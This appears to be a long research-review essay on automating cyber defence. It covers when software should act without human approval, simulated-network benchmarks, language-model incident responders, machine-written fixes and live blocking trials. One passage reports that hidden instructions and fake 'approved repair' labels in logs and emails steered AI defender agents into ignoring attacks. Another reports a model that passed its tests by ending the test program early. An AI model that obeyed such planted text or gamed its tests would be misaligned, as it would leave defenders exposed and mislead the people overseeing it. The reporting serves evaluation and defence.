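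Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled how human review affects the results of a centre with three detection tools. They assumed that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, and that the software acts on whatever the analysts don't review. When analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, the system caught 97% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed everything, it caught 89% and acted on 0.7%. The lower catch rate follows from the assumption that analysts recognise only 90% of attacks, so it is not evidence about real analysts.

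In the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, analysts pick alerts to review at random, so both results change linearly with the share reviewed. For any fixed costs per alert, the best policy is therefore to review everything or nothing, although the paper concludes that the best share lies in between. Reviewing some alerts is best only if the centre chooses which ones, according to the action and the value of p.

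The bank can also act first and review afterwards, which puts the analyst on the loop. If undoing a mistaken action recovers a share r of its harm, asking first is better only when

(1 − p)h(1 − r)C > pD

The bank pays for a review either way, so the review cost drops out and only the harm that nobody can undo remains on the left side. Suppose isolating a laptop by mistake costs $400, and reconnecting it quickly recovers 90% of that. If the alert is 20% likely to be true, the analyst catches 80% of false alarms and waiting costs $2,000, the left side is $26 and the right side is $400, so the software should isolate first. For payments, undoing a shutdown might recover only a quarter of the harm. The left side is then $480,000 and the right side is $180,000, so the software should still ask.

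This works only if somebody is there to undo the mistake. *SecODD* (2026) expresses this condition as the probability that a qualified person overrides an action within a set time, which a centre can estimate from its on-call records and from how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts.

Software can also check an alarm. The playbook's search of past traffic takes seconds and uses few resources, so D and k are close to zero and the search is nearly always worth running. An analyst should therefore get credit only for catching the false alarms that remain after the quick software checks.

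Waiting for more evidence is another kind of check. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) studies a defender who repeatedly chooses between acting and watching longer. It shows that the defender can choose the best times to act by using thresholds, which a real system can apply with little computation.

### Why most alerts are false

The value of p is often much lower than a detection tool's accuracy suggests. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from attacks. Suppose a tool flags 99% of the attack records and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because harmless records outnumber attack records 50,000 to one, the tool raises about 1,000 false alerts and 20 true ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are true. Axelsson calculated that for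 two-thirds of alerts to be true, even a tool that never missed an attack could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000.

At 2%, the bank should block the unused address at once. It shouldn't even wake somebody to ask about shutting down payments.

But applying the rule to one alert at a time can overstate the benefit of blocking, because several alerts may come from the same intrusion. Axelsson's 20 attack records come from only two intrusions, so if stopping an intrusion saves $20,000, the rule counts each saving ten times. Blocking on every alert actually saves at most $40,000 a day, while 1,000 mistaken blocks cost $50,000. If the tool first groups related records into events of ten, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and the mistaken blocks cost $5,000. Automatic blocking then saves more than it costs, even though still only about 2% of alerts are true.

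A second source of evidence raises p quickly. Suppose the traffic search finds suspicious activity for 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first tool's. Out of 1,000 alerts, the search would flag about 18 true ones and 10 false ones. For those alerts, p rises from 2% to 64%, and asking about the payment system becomes reasonable.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar benefit in a simulated company network with 415,040 events a day. Matching single events against known bad patterns detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the same method detected 1%. Combining weak signals about the same person or machine detected 49% with no more than ten false alarms a day.

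False alarms also slow approval. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert and 1,020 arrive evenly over a day, the queue grows by about 30 an hour, and an alert that arrives after three hours waits more than seven hours. D is then much larger than it would be for a single request, and every request to approve a $50 block makes the request about the payment system wait longer. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modelled the choice between investigating alarms and rejecting the flagged activity outright. They found that the better choice depends on how fast alarms pile up and how fast staff clear them, as well as on the cost of damage.

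Analysts may also stop checking alarms carefully if many are false. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but inferred from research on power stations, mills and ships that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

### When delay lets an attack multiply

The cost of waiting rises fastest when an attack copies itself. In July 2001 Code-Red, a worm (a program that spreads between computers without human help), infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used a standard model of infectious disease to ask how quickly defenders would have to react to such a worm. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, the infection grows at the rate

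di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per unit of time while nearly all the other vulnerable machines are still uninfected. Code-Red tried internet addresses at random. At 10 attempts a second, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine would find a new victim about every 20 minutes.

In the simulations, blocking the addresses of infected machines contained the worm if each block took effect within 20 minutes of the infection, because each machine then infected fewer than one other on average. When blocks took two hours or more, the worm reached every vulnerable machine within a day. Filtering out the worm's code allowed a much slower response and worked if it began within two hours, because one description of the code stops every copy, whereas address blocking needs a new entry for each infected machine.

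Faster worms left less time to respond. Against a worm making 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes. A ten-minute wait for approval would let an early Code-Red outbreak grow by about 65%, but a worm ten times faster would grow roughly 150-fold in the same time. A person can usefully decide beforehand what the software may filter against such a worm, but has no time to approve the filter during the outbreak.

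Speed was not enough on its own. When only the 100 largest networks, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, filtered traffic, a worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the filters reacted. Moore and colleagues noted that address blocking could cut off healthy machines by mistake, but their simulations counted only infections. The model therefore shows how much harm delay does, but leaves out C. It also fits the bank's intruder poorly, since a person moving through a few machines doesn't multiply like a worm.

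### One mistake at thousands of firms

The threshold formula covers one defender acting on one alert, not many firms acting on a shared indicator. If 1,000 firms used the same payroll service and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking it, about ten would do so, and the service could help them one by one. If all 1,000 acted on a single indicator with a 1% chance of being wrong, the average would still be ten, but there would be a 1% chance that all of them lost the service at once. The harm would then probably be more than 1,000 times that of one mistaken block, because the service's helpdesk couldn't cope.

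A false shared warning also harms more members than a true one protects. Suppose a sharing centre is 95% sure that an address belongs to an intruder. If the warning is true, the intruder will reach five members tonight, and a ten-minute delay for review will cost them $20,000 in total. If it is false, the address belongs to a payroll service that 300 members use, and blocking it will cost them $1.5 million. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors saves $67,500 on average, while the delay costs $19,000 on average. Asking is worthwhile even at 95% confidence because a mistaken block hurts everyone who uses the address, while the delay hurts only the firms the intruder is about to attack.

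This supports a human check at the sharing centre before release, at least for addresses with many legitimate users. Asking an analyst at each firm would take 1,000 times as much work, and analysts who all read the same notice would tend to make the same mistake. Members can still help by letting a few firms apply the block first.

### Opponents who provoke the response

The formula assumes that false alarms are accidental, but an opponent who knows that certain activity triggers an automatic shutdown may imitate it so that the shutdown does the damage. The alert's past record is then a poor guide to p, because the opponent chooses when false alarms happen. The opponent can also pick the moment when C is highest.

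*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) accounts for attackers who adapt by modelling response as a game between attacker and defender. This is the right framework, but its answers depend on how accurately the model describes the attacker's goals. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that if an adversary can exploit the automatic response, the best policy shifts towards more human review.

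Human review has a similar weakness, since an opponent can also flood the approval queue. Lee and colleagues warned that a response team with too many reports may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks. A cap like the bank's hourly limit on isolations is more robust than approval alone because it holds even if every alert is fake. An opponent would gain little by tricking the bank into blocking a few dozen unused addresses. For the payment system, where a single provoked action is enough to cause harm, the bank needs approval from somebody who can check evidence that the opponent doesn't control.

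### Unreliable probabilities

A confidence score of 85 out of 100 means that 85% of such alerts are true only if the score is well calibrated. The bank can test the calibration by checking a sample of past alerts.

Poor calibration does little harm far from the threshold. If the software estimates p at 5% for the unused address and the true figure is 1%, it should still block at once. But if it estimates p at 90% for the payment system when the true figure is 20%, and shuts the system down without asking, the shutdown loses $600,000 on average.

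The evidence supports having people audit common, minor actions regularly rather than approve each one. An analyst who investigates 200 past blocks can correct the scores for thousands of future ones. The bank has too few past payment shutdowns to correct their scores this way, so it has good reason to require approval for them even when the software reports a p above 84%.

### Who bears the harm

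The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Suppose the bank would bear all $7 million of the ransomware damage but only $200,000 of the $2 million cost of a shutdown, with its customers bearing the rest. If the bank counted only its own losses, its threshold for acting would fall from 29% to about 3%. An analyst may instead set the threshold too high if managers blame staff for outages they cause but not for attacks they miss.

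A bank that warns its peers gets little of the benefit if the warning is right and suffers little of the harm if it is wrong, so it has little reason to send warnings or to check them carefully.

Adding analysts at the bank would not correct this, because they would have the same incentives. The useful human check comes earlier, when somebody who answers for the people at risk, such as the head of payments or a hospital's senior clinician, decides what counts as harm and which actions the software may take. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes such an arrangement, in which an accountable person authorises in advance actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough. The software takes those actions at machine speed, and people audit them afterwards. The software may not take any other action without approval, even if the action can't wait.

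That rule is stricter than the formula, which would let software shut down payments when p is above 84%. It seems better for the bank, because the bank knows little about p for such a rare event and much of the harm would fall on its customers. But if nobody with the authority to approve a shutdown answers the phone on Friday night, the payment system stays on while the ransomware spreads.

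## Simulations and benchmarks: how well machine defenders perform

The formulas for when to act need numbers that few organisations have, such as how often a defender acts on a false alarm and how much damage it prevents when it is right. A simulated network is the safest place to measure them, because the software's mistakes do not affect real users.

### How a simulated network tests a defender

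The simulation contains hosts (computers), the connections between them, an attacker and a defender. A scripted attacker chooses its actions at fixed odds. After scanning a host, for example, it might try to break in half the time and keep exploring the other half. A learning attacker changes its tactics based on what has worked. Each turn, the defender sees alerts from the simulated detection tools and chooses an action. It can monitor a host or analyse it more closely, remove a malicious program, restore the host from a clean copy, set up a decoy, or block traffic between parts of the network. It also has to choose which host to act on, so even small networks offer many options. *Ask the Expert* (2026) gives the defender 54 possible actions in one popular test and 145 in its successor.

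The defender loses points for compromised hosts and, in the better tests, for disrupting users. If a test penalises disruption and most of its alerts are false, a defender that restores a host on every alert can score worse than one that does nothing.

### The CAGE Challenges

The best-known tests of this kind are the CAGE Challenges, which a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries runs on a simulator called CybORG. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) describes how they grew from a single small network in CAGE 1 to an enterprise network in CAGE 4, where a team of defenders, each seeing only part of the network, plays for 500 turns. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which software repeats a task many times and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. *Large Language Models are Autonomous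 Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first study to put language models and reinforcement-learning defenders together in CAGE 4.

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a roadmap for moving such defenders from the lab into operations. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

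They also audited the CAGE 4 scores. The two defenders that other researchers usually compare against, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, score about −191 and −131, where zero is perfect. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a host, which the challenge's published scoring tables don't mention. This penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in a paired comparison. It applies even to orders that the simulator discards because the defender is still busy with its last action. When Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor to KEEP, 65% of the resulting restores were justified, against 46% for KEEP alone, and the network recovered more. The supervised version still scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because of the penalty, so a more accurate defender can rank far below a less accurate one.

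### A network with people at work

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested simulator-trained machine defenders on 37 virtual machines running real operating systems. An automated attacker had two hours. Simulated staff sent emails and opened files, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands on other machines, as intruders also do. The defender could switch off a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. Five people experienced in reading security logs did the same job.

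The table shows the average penalty (lower is better) when the simulated staff were present. The roaming attacker explored widely, while the direct attacker headed for the payroll machine.

| Defender | Roaming attacker: total (damage / disruption) | Direct attacker: total (damage / disruption) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 (10,875 / 0) | 2,883 (2,883 / 0) |
| Acts on every alert | 12,157 (2,050 / 10,107) | 9,525 (1,479 / 8,046) |
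| Reinforcement learning | 14,270 (1,815 / 12,456) | 13,205 (1,435 / 11,770) |
| Same, trained with false alarms | 8,597 (3,032 / 5,565) | 5,812 (1,655 / 4,157) |
| People | 2,875 (1,806 / 1,069) | 2,956 (2,141 / 815) |

Against the direct attacker, the best automated defender caused 4,157 points of disruption to prevent 1,228 points of damage, so the organisation would have been better off without it. Against the roaming attacker, the organisation was better off with it, but people prevented more damage with about a fifth of the disruption. That gap is very large, though only two people faced the roaming attacker. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the gap to people's skill at ignoring false alarms. Adding a few false and missed alerts to the training cut the disruption by more than half, which suggests that the learning defender trained without them had learned to treat nearly every alert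 as an attack.

### Language models that plan a response

Reinforcement-learning defenders need somebody to turn the network into numbers first. A language model can read the logs directly. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built a responder around a fairly small model, which they trained on 50,000 examples. It works in a loop:

1. It reads the logs and judges whether the defender has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the intruder, closed the weakness and restored service.
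2. It guesses the attacker's tactics and proposes three possible actions.
3. For each action, it predicts the result and the next alerts, then simulates three complete recoveries.
4. It picks the action with the shortest average recovery.
5. It compares the alerts that follow with its predictions. If they differ significantly, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests a better guess about the tactics, and the responder plans again.

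At the fictional bank, the responder might isolate the loan officer's laptop and predict that the alerts will stop. If the administrator's account then starts searching the staff directory, the prediction was wrong, and the responder should consider whether the intruder has stolen another login.

On incidents from four public datasets, the responder recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with similar failure rates. The test measured time in invented units, counting one for each action, one more if the action was unnecessary, and 20 for a failed recovery. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were unnecessary, although it had also advised the responder. Replanning helped only a little, possibly because the test incidents typically needed just five actions. The responder was worse at predicting alerts during normal activity than during attacks, since false alarms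 follow no pattern. This is a problem because the responder changes its plan when alerts don't match its predictions.

Planning took about 20 minutes per incident on one high-end processor. A plan begun at 18:50, when the intruder took over the laptop, would have been ready at 19:10, five minutes after the intruder started using the administrator's account.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested how well language models investigate a break-in and plan repairs. They gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised cloud servers, along with a security product's alerts, and asked them to reconstruct the attack and write a repair plan. Three other language models graded the answers against 280 checks written by security experts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4%, but no model found and planned repairs for every problem on any server. On average, the models found 75%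 of the direct traces of the intrusion, but only 59% of the mechanisms that would let the intruder back in after a clean-up. Their repair plans were worse than their investigations and tended to stop after the obvious first fix.

Human approval is a weak safeguard against that kind of error. A plan to delete the fake support tool and reset the loan officer's password looks sensible, and an analyst may well approve it. The analyst would have to repeat much of the investigation to notice that the plan leaves behind a scheduled task that reinstalls the tool.

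The wording of a question can also change a model's advice. Sleeba C and Nath (2026) illustrate this in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, a survey of tools that could help police officers in the first hour of an incident. They asked DeepSeek in five ways whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware. Three answers were yes and two were no. The answer was yes when the prompt said "I think my system is infected" but no when it said "My system is infected". They consider "no" correct because switching off erases the computer's memory, which may hold the keys needed to recover the files, but they note that official guidance conflicts. Five selected answers can't provide an error rate, but they show why testers should ask each question in several ways, especially when the action is irreversible.

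### Language models that act

Some tests let the model change the network. In *PocketAgents* (2026), AI agents contained the attack at the first machine in 13 of 18 trials, and made their first block 26 to 76 seconds after starting work. That is fast enough for nearly all the intruders in CrowdStrike's figures. In one failed trial, GPT-4o mini, an older model, didn't format its report as required, so the software blocked nothing, and the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Every trial contained an attack, so the trials didn't measure a false-alarm rate.

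In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added defending agents, which AISI's December test lacked, to cyber ranges where an AI attacker had previously met no resistance. In a military exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 defended them. In a business network, the same model reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller specialised model detected the attacker there ten times sooner, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and then locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The lead researchers' company sells security AI. The score also counted only what the attacker captured, so a defender would have lost no points for breaking a service.

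Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, did charge for mistaken containment. An AI agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account while the attack continues. Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each:

| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
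| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often hit harmless machines or accounts as well. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Every incident was a real attack, yet Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in more than a third of them. Each model faced 40 incidents, so the error rates could be off by 12 to 15 percentage points, and developers have since released much stronger models. Barnes also acknowledges a flaw in the scoring, which limits the total penalty for wrong actions and doesn't penalise missed attacks. DeepSeek therefore got the highest score despite making a mistake in 65% of incidents.

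Attackers can also write some of the evidence that the models read. In the same test, instructions hidden in emails and logs and adapted to the situation influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of incidents. Canale found that plausible excuses worked better than instructions. An attacker who labelled a program as an approved emergency repair, and could retry up to eight times, got a small Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated.

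Even without such tricks, letting language models filter alerts was risky. In Canale's simulation, they closed about 90% of the false alarms but also removed every trace of 31% to 44% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue. A safer design used a fixed policy to send the riskiest alerts directly to people and let the model close the rest only if it was highly confident. With this design, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in the first three simulated networks and four of 23 in three new ones.

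### Machine-written fixes

The bank's intruder reached the file server through a flaw that already had a fix. Software can now write fixes for flaws that have none. The largest contest for such software was the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, which held its final in August 2025. Entries had to find flaws in open-source software, prove they existed and fix them without human help, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

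According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. The teams found 54 (77%) and fixed 43 (61%). A fix took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA also gives higher rates of 86% and 68%, which match the same counts divided by 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote fixes for 11 of these, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C programs.

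These results are impressive, but a fix can pass a benchmark and still be wrong. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that most tests accept a fix if the sample attack stops working and the program still passes its existing checks. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 fixes by GPT-4o, an old model, that prevented the crash they targeted. Ten were plausibly correct, seven changed the right part of the program without addressing the cause, and 14 were wrong. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested the security and function of 319 machine-written fixes for 64 Java flaws, and only 24.8% passed every test. The fixes usually preserved most of the program's function but left it open to attack.

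Better tests include more attempts to break the fix. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) runs a 12-hour automated search for variants of the crash, then has people judge whether the surviving fixes address the cause. This is also a reasonable standard for fixes written by people, which can be incomplete too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in the widely used software PyYAML, Pillow and Django that led to new security advisories. Automation adds the risk that a model learns to satisfy the test instead of repairing the program. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) recounts a case in which a model, asked to make all the tests pass, learned to end the test program before the tests ran.

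A fix for the bank's file server could pass all these tests and still cause an outage. The software's maker can't test it with the bank's loan program, its unusual settings or the number of people who log in on a Monday morning. The fix might also work but fail to remove an intruder who got in last week. It makes sense to let software write and test fixes freely, because a bad draft harms nobody. Somebody who knows the program being fixed should decide whether to accept the fix, and the bank should install it on a few machines first.

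### More flaws than fixes

Automation has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than their repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 flaws to the people who maintain the software and knew of 97 fixes, according to an extract posted by Openwall (2026). Anthropic has since listed 37,966 candidate flaws and 5,087 reports. In a critical review in autumn 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws, or roughly one for every 25 reports.

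Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so, and others may still be working on recent reports. But some reports should not have been sent. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, and says that five reports about the program curl produced one confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that the company lowered its totals on 2 November after finding many duplicates.

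Anthropic identifies human review as the slowest step in its process. Sending unreviewed reports saves the finder time but passes the work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. After its contest, DARPA tried to involve maintainers by offering the finalists up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. It also tracked how the finalists worked with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A report that comes with a tested fix and somebody who can answer questions is much more useful than a report alone.

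### Small networks, known attackers and invented costs

Researchers can rerun a simulated attack a hundred times and change one thing each time, which makes simulation good at exposing failures such as a defender locking itself out. Good scores are harder to interpret because test networks are small. Nyberg and colleagues used a network of 37 machines, and the comparable experiments they found all used fewer than ten. A large bank may have tens of thousands. When Canale increased the simulated staff and traffic tenfold, one detection method, limited to ten false alarms a day, went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%.

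Benchmarks also test defenders against attackers that are too familiar. Rice and colleagues changed the CAGE 4 attacker so that it spent less time exploring and more time doing damage, and both leading defenders lost about six times as many points. Canale wrote ten new types of attack after tuning the detection rules, and the best method's detection rate fell from 97% on the familiar types to 30% on the new ones. On real login records from a US laboratory, the methods found the test intruders only once without exceeding the false-alarm limit. A defender's score against a known attack script is therefore probably close to the best it will achieve.

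The penalty for disruption is the hardest number to get right because it rests on someone's judgement. Nyberg and colleagues rated how much each machine's availability mattered from 1 to 5. With those ratings, acting on every alert did worse than doing nothing against the roaming attacker (12,157 points against 10,875, where lower is better). If the disruption penalty were halved, the rule would score about 7,100 and look worthwhile. A bank using such a test should replace the ratings with its own estimates, including the effect of the card settlement job not running, and check whether the same defender still scores best when those estimates are halved or doubled.

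## Live trials: automatic blocking and containment in working networks

In a working network, a mistaken block cuts off a real supplier or employee, and many organisations hesitate to let software take that risk. Two early live trials therefore used only the mildest response, which was to block addresses, domains and files. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a non-profit research centre in Maryland, led both trials, one with financial firms and the other with US state governments. Other software now disables accounts and isolates machines without human approval, but most of the evidence about how well it works comes from its makers.

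### Three financial firms and their sharing centre

*IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes the laboratory's trial with FS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for financial firms, and three of its members. From October 2017 the researchers watched and interviewed the staff who handled incoming warnings. They then designed the trial with the participants and ran it from April to September 2018. Each firm used its own network, tools and rules.

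The centre's software took indicators from emailed reports, scored each one from 0 to 3 and published it to the firms. The last column shows how the fictional bank might use the scores.

| Score | Meaning | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the allow list | Ignore it |
| 1 | Default; not determined | Search for it, but block nothing |
| 2 | One source corroborates it | Block it if nobody at the bank uses it |
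| 3 | Several sources corroborate it | Block it unless many people use it |

The designers set three rules for the scale. The default score must do no harm, each score must lead to a different action, and software must do all the scoring for consistency. The second rule is a good test for any scoring system, since a firm that treats a 2 and a 3 alike doesn't need both. However, the scale counts how many sources agree, and several may be repeating one original report. Apart from the allow list, it also doesn't estimate the damage from a mistaken block.

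Frick found the software's scores consistent with the centre's manual process. The comparison covered 1,645 distinct indicators that appeared in both the automated feed and the centre's existing portal. Their average score was 2.07. They made up 31% of the portal's 5,275 entries, so the comparison does not show how the software would have scored the rest.

The gain in speed was much clearer:

| Stage | With automation | By hand |
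|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 1 min | 5 h 49 min |
| Begin a response at the firm | 3 min | 4 h |
| Finish the response and close the ticket | 3 h 3 min | 10 min |
| Total | 3 h 7 min | 9 h 59 min |

### Three hours in the approval queue

Automation made the whole process about three times faster but the last stage 18 times slower. A person had to approve and close every indicator at that stage, and the average wait was about three hours, or 98% of the total time with automation. If the last stage had taken ten minutes, as it did by hand, the total would have been about 14 minutes.

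About 84% of the time saved came from the sharing centre. At the firms, the time from receiving an indicator to closing the ticket fell only from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes. Under the manual process, an indicator waited about four hours before anyone started on it, and the work then took ten minutes. With automation, the software started within minutes, but the ticket then waited three hours for a person.

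The harm done by the wait is less clear, because Frick gives one average for firms that ran different versions of the process. The options included automatically blocking every indicator that nobody inside the firm had contacted, and asking an analyst at each critical decision. In some cases the address may have stayed open for three hours, while in others the software may already have blocked it and only the paperwork remained.

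A few tickets that sat in the queue overnight could also produce a three-hour average even if most took 20 minutes. Frick describes the one-minute and 5-hour-49-minute figures as medians in one place and averages in another, so the totals may mix the two.

Even so, the queue is direct evidence of a problem that the theory predicts. Frick said that as firms expand automation, the first things to cause problems are the growing number of processes that need a person and the limits in software licences. Frick advised building each process so that a firm can easily remove the human steps as it grows more comfortable with automation. None of the three firms had used security automation before the trial, and all three planned to use it afterwards.

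### The low-regret method

The laboratory developed its low-regret method so that firms could shorten the queue by asking analysts fewer questions instead of hiring more analysts. Kim Watson, the technical director of the laboratory's automation programme, summed up the method as "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry", according to Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes*.

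An analyst reviewing an indicator normally asks whether it is malicious. Under the low-regret method, the analyst instead asks whether blocking it would cause harm if it were benign. Frick (2021), in *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, explains that attackers have often stopped using an indicator by the time it can be proved malicious. Potential harm is usually quicker to assess, and software can do much of the assessment from records.

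A sharing centre first selects indicators that came with some sign of malice, such as a match with a known attack pattern. It removes any on an allow list of services its sector depends on, then applies quick tests to the rest. A newly registered domain is unlikely to be essential to any business, and an address that has only ever hosted one or two domains is safer to block than one that hosts thousands. The centre publishes the indicators that pass, with its reasons, and its analysts study the others.

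The firm that receives them can run a better test, because it can see its own traffic. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. Discard indicators that the firm's own rules mark as false positives.
2. Discard those that its tools already block.
3. Send anything on the firm's allow list to an analyst.
4. Search the firm's records for any contact with the indicator. If there has never been any, block it automatically.
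5. Check the remaining indicators against logs, reputation services and the firm's policy. Block those that meet its threshold and send the others to an analyst.
6. Keep a record of every block, and make each one easy to undo.

The order matters because reputation services often limit how many queries a customer can make, and searching the firm's own records first settles most cases without a query. The method also moves the analyst from "in the loop", approving each block, to "on the loop", reviewing how the blocking performs. Frick reports that this used analysts' time more efficiently in the laboratory's trials, but gives no hours or costs.

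According to Frick, 99% of incoming indicators that are not false positives can pass the test in step 4 in the best case. A sharing centre can clear a much smaller share, about a third of incoming threat data in the laboratory's trials, probably because it can't see whether any given member uses an address.

### Four states and a county

The laboratory tested the method with state governments in 2019 and 2020, with funding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County in Arizona took part, along with MS-ISAC, the sharing centre for state and local governments. According to CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, the average time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes.

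The three-minute trial shows that governments with ordinary tools could run the whole sequence in minutes once they let software make the routine decisions. Three minutes leaves no time for an approval queue, unlike the three hours in the financial trial. The two trials had different participants and starting points, so the difference between their times doesn't measure the effect of removing approval.

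The speed also changed what analysts did. Frick, quoted in Route Fifty, said security teams began to give indicators higher priority because the indicators now arrived early enough to be useful. MS-ISAC later offered the feed to its members across the country. CISA and the laboratory published 85 sample workflows, 34 of them based on the trial, for other governments to adapt.

CISA says the feed gives members confidence that an indicator is malicious and near certainty that blocking it will not disrupt their work. The low-regret test supports only the second claim. A week-old domain that sets off an alert may belong to a criminal, but it may also belong to a new catering company with a badly configured website. The states would not regret blocking it, but the caterer might then be unable to email any of them. The test covers harm to the organisation that blocks, but not to whoever it blocks.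 That is tolerable for one firm's firewall, but less so for a feed that governments across the country apply automatically.

### What a harmless block is worth

A block that affects no traffic is very unlikely to do harm, but it protects the bank only if an attacker later tries to use that address against it. Suppose the fictional bank receives 1,000 valid indicators in a week and has never contacted 990 of them. If attackers would have used one in 500 of those against the bank before the blocks expired, the 990 blocks stop about two attempts. That is still worthwhile, since the blocks have almost no downside. The 99% measures how much work software can take off the analysts, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks the blocks stop. For example, a feed of addresses that criminals use only against Australian mining companies would score close to 100% at the bank without protecting it.

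The other ten indicators are more urgent. Somebody at the bank has already contacted those addresses, so each is either a legitimate service or a sign that an intruder may be inside. The method rightly does not block them on the traffic test alone, but some will join the analyst's queue. On the Friday of the attack, 203.0.113.57 would have failed that test at the bank, because the loan officer's laptop was already communicating with it, but passed at hundreds of other firms that received the warning. The low-regret method is therefore better at protecting later victims than the first. A firm that adopts it should spend the time it saves on indicators that have already appeared in its own traffic, and respond to them within minutes.

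The test also depends on how far back the records go. Frick's 2021 version checks whether anyone has ever contacted the address, while the sample workflow in the financial trial searched only the previous 30 days. A tax service that the bank uses once a quarter would usually look unused in a 30-day search. This is a good reason to keep blocks easy to undo and to have somebody available to undo them if one stops the quarterly filing.

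The only published figure on attacks stopped comes from one state in the second trial. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that the state received a warning early enough to block 270,000 attacks on the day the source first appeared, and half a million over several days. The laboratory doesn't say what it counts as an attack. One machine trying passwords or scanning for weaknesses can make thousands of attempts an hour, so a single persistent source may account for the whole figure. The state's other defences might have stopped most of those attempts anyway. Without a comparison group, the figure can't show whether the feed prevented any break-ins.

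Both trials were small, with three firms in one and five governments in the other, and neither assigned participants to automation at random. The laboratory compared the new process with the old one and was reporting on a framework it had built itself. It published detailed times but no count of mistaken blocks, which a cautious manager would want first. The trials provide good evidence that automation makes blocking much faster, because a fall from days to minutes is too large for a weak design to explain. They provide poor evidence on whether the participants suffered fewer successful attacks.

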